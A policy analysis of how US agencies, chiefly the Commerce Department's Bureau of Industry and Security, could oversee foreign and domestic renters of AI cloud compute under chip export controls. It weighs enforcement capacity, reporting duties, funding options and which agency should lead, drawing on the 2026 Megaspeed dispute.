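All of these cases involved hardware crossing a border. BIS detained 705 shipments and seized 232 in fiscal year 2025, but it cannot detain or seize a cloud rental. Investigators would need contracts, access logs and ownership papers to prove that a restricted-country company used chips in Malaysia, and many of those records are held abroad by companies that a US subpoena may not reach.

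### Five kinds of capacity

BIS could probably receive a few thousand more reports. Its exporter services office answered 35,516 telephone and email inquiries in fiscal year 2025, and software can check whether a report is complete. According to the Heritage Foundation, BIS still relies on systems built in 2006 and 2008. It might therefore be easier to build a small separate database for compute reports than to add one to those systems.

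An analyst reviewing the reports has to match names, compare orders and decide which cases an agent should investigate. The inspector general found failures at this stage even when there were few files.

BIS may have to decide questions that need an engineer, such as whether two data centers really operate as one or whether a supposed recommender system could also run a chatbot. Kessler requested $11.7 million for 38 more engineers and technical experts, who would help with license decisions and enforcement cases across every controlled technology. BIS doesn't appear to publish how many of its current staff understand AI workloads. Reviewing a report that only adds up chip counts would require little of this expertise, which is another reason to keep forms simple.

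BIS's 299 enforcement positions include analysts and officers abroad as well as agents. These staff handle far more than chip cases. The convictions BIS listed for fiscal year 2025 involved guns bound for Mexico, aircraft parts for Venezuela and toxins for China. Even so, BIS investigations led to the conviction of 65 people and companies that year.

BIS can impose large fines once it has a case. BIS reports that criminal and civil penalties from its cases rose from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025. In February 2026 it announced a $252 million settlement with the equipment maker Applied Materials, more than Congress gave the whole bureau that year. But the totals depend heavily on a few companies. Cadence Design Systems paid $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties for 2025.

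Peters argues that the maximum fine is still too low, at about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. He contrasts it with a limit of about $1.2 million per violation for arms exports. The comparison is weak for large compute rentals, because the maximum fine already exceeds $1.2 million for any order worth more than $600,000. A higher maximum would matter more for small sales of sensitive items.

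On this evidence, BIS seems to be shortest of capacity for analysis and follow-up. Kessler's statement suggests that investigators are overloaded too, and he may be right that they are the main constraint in criminal cases. But the evidence that investigators are short of time comes mostly from BIS itself, while outside auditors documented the missed follow-up case by case. Missed follow-up also wastes investigators' time, because agents cannot choose the best leads if nobody has recorded them. BIS may be even shorter of the technical judgment needed for disputes about AI workloads, but there is too little public information to tell.

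### Should reporting wait until BIS is rebuilt?

A skeptic could say that more reports would be pointless until BIS can deal with what it already has. Providers would pay to prepare reports that nobody read, and customers would give up some privacy. Unread reports could even help a guilty provider. If it had told BIS about a suspicious customer and heard nothing for a year, it might argue that it reasonably took the silence as approval. The Drug Enforcement Administration's experience with opioid data supports this view, because the agency had good data but did not act on it in time.

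Supporters of reporting can answer that the duty changes behavior before anyone reads the report. A provider that must report a customer's ultimate parent has to ask for the name, and a customer that wants to hide it has to lie in writing, which some will decide is too risky. But this depends on providers and customers believing that BIS might check the reports, and banks largely ignored their reporting duties when they expected no enforcement. A few public cases based on the reports each year might be enough to sustain that belief. BIS's higher fines may also help, although they don't show whether violations have fallen.

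Reports also preserve evidence. According to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, BIS generally has five years to bring a penalty case and favors extending the limit to ten. A 2027 report that names the Singapore company's fund could become valuable in 2030 if an informant then revealed who was behind the fund. Providers could instead keep the same records until BIS asked for them. That works reasonably well for an American provider, which must answer a subpoena. But a Malaysian reseller might refuse to hand over its records, or might have closed by then, so the case for reporting at the time is stronger when the records are abroad.

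Another argument for reporting is that it would give Congress a reason to fund the bureau. Congress does respond to visible needs. GAO found that 60% of BIS's budget growth from 2013 to 2024 came in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, mostly for work following Russia's invasion of Ukraine and for a new office on technology supply chains. But GAO also found that BIS had made no comprehensive workforce plan since 2016 and could not show how it had arrived at its staffing requests. Unread reports alone would be weak evidence that BIS needs more money. If BIS recorded how long each report took to examine, it could tell Congress how many more reports another analyst could handle.

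These replies justify a small reporting duty more easily than a broad one. Reports can deter misuse and form an archive without an analyst reviewing every file, but someone has to act on enough of them for customers to notice. BIS could begin with large orders whose ultimate parent is unknown, where the false-alarm problem is smallest, and add other cases once its staff were keeping up.

### Ways to add capacity

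Organizations with quite different politics support more money for BIS. They include the conservative Heritage Foundation and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which urged Congress to approve the requested increase of $215 million. The request would pay for 290 more agents but only 57 more positions to generate leads and help prosecute cases. If follow-up is the main weakness, BIS could ask for fewer agents and more analysts, or at least hire the analysts earlier. Mondaq notes that BIS's statement on the request offers nothing to build up licensing, guidance and outreach, so exporters shouldn't expect faster decisions.

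The 2027 request includes no increase for the part of BIS that would have handled filings under the 2024 cloud proposal. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024), the Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services would have collected yearly certifications from every US provider. Each would have covered the provider's verification tools, its foreign resellers and the number of customers it had failed to verify, among many other items. Kessler says the office is now focusing on foreign technology in cars, and he expects its workload to stay steady. If Commerce revived the proposal, it would first have to find staff to handle the filings.

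The 2018 export control law forbids BIS to charge for license applications, so Congress would have to change the law before BIS could collect fees. The State Department, which licenses arms exports, charges manufacturers and exporters an annual registration fee. If BIS received 1,000 advanced-chip applications a year, a fee of $11,700 on each would cover the $11.7 million it wants for engineers. That fee would be about 0.14% of the price of an order the size of the Singapore company's. BIS should charge it whether it grants or refuses the license, so that approving an application earns it nothing extra. Small companies would need a lower rate.

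Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Figures from Peters offer some support. His unit received $87 million in fiscal year 2025, and its cases produced $192 million in penalties and more than $81 million in forfeitures. But an average return does not show how much an additional agent would bring in, and one large settlement can distort a whole year's figures. Letting BIS keep the fines would also encourage it to pursue rich American companies over front companies that cannot pay.

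Paying informants looks more promising. Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program, Eyes BIS Budget Increase* (2025) reports that the Senate Appropriations Committee urged BIS to reward people who report illegal chip exports. Bill text from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) already lets BIS spend money on awards to informants. An employee who knows that a fund is a front can supply documents an analyst would take months to find. But more tips would add to the queue, so BIS would need someone to sort them quickly.

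According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, BIS has no plans to add automatic alerts to its case system because it intends to overhaul its technology altogether. The overhaul could take years. In the meantime, a weekly list of open cases, sorted by age, would show supervisors which were overdue. If BIS used software to compare compute reports, each match would still need a named official to act on it by a deadline.

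BIS has hired quickly before. In 2022 it used emergency money for Ukraine to create 57 temporary positions, and by 2024 it had made 56 of them permanent, GAO found. It could hire compute analysts the same way. The Energy Department already reviews export licenses, and its national laboratories run some of the world's largest supercomputers, so it could lend BIS a few of their engineers to help judge whether a data center's description of its workloads is plausible. Engineers at cloud companies have more relevant experience, but if they were lent to BIS they would see competitors' orders. Any outside expert would need time to get a security clearance and learn the rules, and may not be ready in time for the applications due by February 17.

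## Which US agency should be in charge?

More staff would help whichever agency took on cloud customers, but that agency doesn't have to be BIS's export control office. Seven offices in five departments have some claim to the job, and in 2026 Cabinet members publicly argued over decisions that BIS formally makes.

### What the job requires

The agency needs legal authority over the relevant customers. For chip controls those are foreign companies, but Egan and Heim also wanted the government to know about the largest American developers. The agency needs engineers who can question a provider's account of its data center, and secure systems, because a leaked file would let competitors see a cloud company's orders. It also needs access to intelligence and the power to inspect and punish companies.

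Finally, the agency should have no duty to promote the industry, because officials who are supposed to increase chip sales will find it harder to refuse one. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whom President Trump put in charge of AI policy in October, sees no conflict. "We promoted both aviation and safety at the same time," he said, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. But Congress ended the aviation regulator's dual mandate in 1996, after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people. Clayton's other example, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he used to chair, is better because it still has to both encourage investment and protect investors. But protecting investors often encourages investment, since people who expect fraud stop buying shares, whereas a refused chip sale is simply lost revenue.

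| Candidate | Authority over compute providers now | Does its department have an office in the US intelligence community? | Stake in the industry's growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS, export controls | Licenses the hardware; its power over rentals is in dispute | No | Commerce has a legal duty to promote trade |
| BIS, Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services | Can regulate US providers' foreign customers | No | The same |
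| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | None; companies cooperate voluntarily | No | The same |
| FinCEN | None | Yes | None specific to AI |
| Justice Department, National Security Division | Can restrict deals that expose Americans' data; prosecutes export crimes | Yes | None |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Can require reports of cyberattacks under a 2022 law | Yes | Little |
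| Energy Department | None, though it reviews export licenses | Yes | Buys supercomputers and offers land for AI data centers |

### Three offices in Commerce

BIS's export control side can deny a foreign data center its next shipment of chips, which is the threat the data center takes most seriously. The law also generally requires BIS to keep license applicants' information confidential. If another agency checked the renters, the officials who knew who used the chips would not be the ones deciding who could buy more.

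The main argument against BIS is that it is part of the Commerce Department, which by statute exists to "foster, promote, and develop the foreign and domestic commerce" of the United States. Since 2025 the department has also run a program to help American companies export complete AI systems. BIS has no promotional duty of its own, but it reports to a secretary who does. BIS also has little authority over American customers at home, because export law mostly concerns what goes to foreigners.

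The Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services, the part of BIS that was to run the 2024 cloud proposal, has different powers, which come from the president's emergency economic authority. It used them in 2024 to ban sales of the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software. That ban required it to judge whether a hostile government could control a supplier, which is similar to judging whether a Chinese company controls a cloud customer. Trump's 2021 order still stands, so the office could finish the customer identification rule and cover the data centers in Virginia that the November 2026 rule leaves out. It could probably also reach a Delaware subsidiary with a Chinese parent, but it could not reach a purely American customer. It would need more staff.

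The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, is part of Commerce's standards agency. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the voluntary system Trump ordered in June 2026 for the government to examine the most capable models before release. Commerce manages the reviews, which have covered models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026). The center could therefore tell BIS whether a training run looked dangerous or whether a "recommender system" could also generate text, but someone else would have to investigate the Singapore company's fund. The center cannot compel answers, and companies might show it less if it could fine them. When Commerce gave the center its present name in 2025, it also told the center to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

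### FinCEN and the Justice Department

FinCEN already receives large numbers of sensitive reports and lets hundreds of agencies search them. FinCEN might find that a bank had reported the Singapore company's fund years earlier, which BIS would learn only by asking. FinCEN's parent department, the Treasury, chairs the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which spends much of its time working out who is behind foreign investors.

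FinCEN knows little about data centers, and its rules cover "financial institutions." The Treasury can add businesses to that category if their work resembles that of a listed business or their cash transactions are useful to investigators. The list includes banks and travel agencies, but renting out chips hardly resembles any business on it. FinCEN's security record is also mixed. A FinCEN adviser leaked more than 2,000 suspicious activity reports to BuzzFeed News, and a court sentenced her to six months in prison in 2021.

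The National Security Division has already built something close to a customer check. Its bulk-data rules, in force since April 2025, restrict deals that would give China, Russia and four other countries access to large collections of Americans' personal data. The rules extend to companies at least 50% owned by parties from those countries. American companies in some of these deals must verify who their vendors are, arrange audits and keep records for ten years. The division can also work with the FBI and obtain search warrants, which would help when a fund manager refuses to answer questions.

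However, those rules protect Americans' data from vendors, whereas chip controls have to stop customers from getting compute. The 50% test would also miss the fund's 40% stake. The larger problem is that prosecutors would receive routine files on companies that nobody suspects. A supervisor needs companies to ask questions early, but a provider unsure whether it had made a mistake would probably call its lawyer before calling the division. The division is well suited to handling the few cases that deserve criminal investigation.

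### CISA and the Energy Department

CISA is best suited to the hacking threat behind the 2021 order. It works with cloud companies during cyberattacks and could warn several of them about the same customer. But chip controls are far from its expertise, and it lost about a third of its staff in 2025. In January 2024, hackers also got into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security plans and the names of people the plants had submitted for terrorism screening. CISA found no evidence that they took anything, but a database of chip orders would be an obvious target.

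The Energy Department has the strongest technical case. Its laboratories employ supercomputer engineers, and they also handle nuclear secrets, so they could store the reports safely. But the department would need authority it lacks, and it would have to learn to supervise companies it does business with. In October 2025, for example, it announced a plan with Nvidia and Oracle for a machine with 100,000 Nvidia chips. In 1974, Congress moved nuclear regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission to a separate commission, and the department descends from the part that kept developing nuclear technology. Lending its engineers to the lead agency would use the department's main strength and avoid most of the conflict of interest.

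### Who decided in 2026?

Under the written rules, Commerce leads on export controls and other departments have a vote. The dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, suggests that a lot depends on which agency leads.

Megaspeed has reportedly bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia chips, and Chinese firms have used chips through similar companies, according to the Associated Press's *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). BIS began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and later handed the case to the Justice Department, which is examining whether the company broke export control laws. Megaspeed has said there is "no evidence" that it sent chips to China.

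In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, adding that "Commerce has the pen" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*). *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) cites sources who said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had resisted because he feared escalating the trade war with China. The sources also described Bessent confronting him about it at the White House. Commerce called that account false.

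Lutnick's critics may have had enough votes to add a company to the Entity List. A majority of the list's committee can add one, and if the Treasury took part, it, State and Defense would have held three of the five votes. But under the committee's rules, the 30-day limit for a vote starts when the chair, Commerce, circulates a proposal, and there is no public record of whether it did. Curi and Caputo found that Commerce had not added a company to the list in more than a year.

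Rogelberg also cites a *New York Times* report on a $7 billion deal for Oracle to lease chips to the Chinese company Tencent. When officials approached Oracle about canceling the deal, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, reportedly said that Lutnick had concerns because canceling it would halt the shipment of 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips. If that account is right, officials considered lost chip sales in a decision about a single cloud customer, which is the conflict that critics of putting Commerce in charge would predict. The *Times* also reported that Kessler stopped the Megaspeed investigation after Nvidia intervened, but a person familiar with the investigation told the Associated Press that Nvidia had not intervened.

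Lutnick's reported reasoning is not necessarily improper. A president may decide that listing one company is not worth a new trade fight, and Trump said that Lutnick may have delayed for that reason. It also isn't clear that the Treasury would always be stricter. Bessent led the trade talks with China, and the truce that followed suspended BIS's 50% rule. Moving the job to the Treasury would separate it from the duty to promote exports, but the secretary in charge would still have trade deals to protect.

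Two days after Bessent's complaint, BIS released the November 2026 rule and said it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale thinks this wording underscores a split over whether to issue the rule. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, said it was unprecedented for BIS to distance itself from its own rule, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese firms’ remote access to AI chips*. The rule still went out in Kessler's name because export control law gives Commerce the power to issue it.

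BIS's staff have to explain what counts as a linked data center and whether the recommender exception is really available, although other officials apparently wrote those passages. This could cause trouble for providers, because the Treasury may object if BIS reads the rule narrowly, and providers cannot safely rely on an answer that another department disputes.

Commerce may soon have a new secretary. Several Republican senators have called on Howard Lutnick to resign, and he is due to testify in Congress on December 17, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *GOP senators call for Howard Lutnick's resignation*, which summarizes reporting by The Hill. The senators also want to know why he took so long to ban Megaspeed from buying chips, so the ban seems to be in place by now. A new secretary might act faster, but the chair would still control when the committee votes.

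### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4 to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

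The group adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days to do its work (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Its deadline is therefore about February 12, five days before existing data centers need licenses under the November 2026 rule. It has three committees (CNA, *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*). Michael leads the one on reporting and response, Kupor the one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson the one on law enforcement. Michael's committee is supposed to develop ways for AI developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks and similar problems. The charter also reportedly proposes examining whether the law should require such warnings (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

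These tasks concern companies that build AI models. None of the public accounts mentions checking customers who rent compute, although a developer's report of a stolen model and a provider's report of a suspicious renter could easily be about the same event.

The Force could decide which agency leads, since its members include Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and it reports directly to the president. Kupor has said that the Force may divide AI regulation among agencies. But Curi describes Michael as wary of new regulation, and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser who is leading the Force's risk study, shares that view, while Bessent and Wiles have encouraged some oversight.

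The Force also cannot create legal powers. Clayton expects the FTC or the Justice Department to handle wrongdoing, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has criticized the project for lacking authorization from Congress. Members did not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Making Clayton the permanent supervisor would also mean that foreign customers who already fear that American cloud reporting threatens their trade secrets would be sending their files to the head of US intelligence.

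### One lead or a split?

In American banking, FinCEN receives and analyzes reports from financial institutions, while the Federal Reserve and other regulators examine banks. Examiners already know how a bank works, and FinCEN can compare reports from every kind of institution. The risk is that nobody feels responsible for the whole system. Regulators had warned TD Bank for years about its transaction monitoring before it pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to commit money laundering and paid about $3 billion in penalties.

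Australia's AUSTRAC and Canada's FINTRAC each collect reports and enforce the reporting rules. A combined agency knows which reports it should have received and can punish a company for not sending them. In 2018 AUSTRAC won A$700 million from the Commonwealth Bank in a case that included more than 53,000 late reports of large cash transactions.

The combined model suits compute partly because there may be only a few dozen large providers, so a second agency would duplicate a small staff. Splitting the work would also add to the gaps in information sharing that GAO found between the departments that review export licenses.

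The Megaspeed dispute is evidence against a single lead agency, since one that does not want to act can hold up everyone else. Splitting the role would have given a second department the reports, but several departments already knew about Megaspeed and still could not get it listed. They needed a way to force a decision, like the one the foreign investment committee has. The committee gets 45 days to review a deal and up to 45 more to investigate it, with a short extension in unusual cases, and it can then send the deal to the president. A compute rule could let any participating department trigger similar deadlines, so that a disagreement over a customer would reach the president within three months.

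On this evidence, BIS is the most practical supervisor for foreign data centers, if a joint unit of staff from the Treasury, Justice and Energy departments receives the same reports at the same time as BIS and can demand a decision. The case for BIS is weaker for American customers, because export law gives it little authority over them and reporting would mostly serve safety.

### What would need a new law?

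The president can assign part of this work by executive order because he holds emergency economic powers and can choose which agency uses them. Biden used such an order to put the Justice Department in charge of the bulk-data rules. American customers are harder to reach with these powers. In September 2024, BIS proposed using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, to make American companies report on very large training runs and computing clusters. It does not appear to have finished that rule. The act's survey powers also suit occasional questionnaires better than permanent supervision.

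| Choice | Could the government do it without Congress? |
|---|---|
| Make US providers identify foreign customers, under Commerce | Yes, by finishing that part of the 2024 proposal |
| Give that duty to the Treasury or Justice | Yes, with a new executive order |
| Bring back reports on foreign customers' AI training | Yes, with a new executive order |
| Create a joint analysis unit and a deadline for disputes | Mostly, by order and by changing the committee's rules |
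| License rented compute as such | Disputed; the Remote Access Security Act would settle it in BIS's favor |
| Require checks on American customers | Probably not, apart from limited surveys |
| Treat cloud providers like banks under FinCEN, with the same protection from lawsuits | No |
| Let the AI center or CISA inspect and fine providers | No |
| Move chip licensing out of Commerce | No, because the 2018 law gives the job to the Commerce Secretary |

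No bill appears to give all of these tasks to one agency. The Cloud Security Act covers only voluntary reports, and the Remote Access Security Act would not create a reporting system. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department evaluate advanced AI models, but it covers developers, not the cloud companies that rent computing power to them.

Congress came closest to putting one agency in charge in April 2024, when Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed that companies renting out large amounts of AI hardware should vet their customers and report to a single overseer. They said the overseer could be a new interagency body, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency. Their bill that December would have given the job to an office in Commerce, but it lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later.
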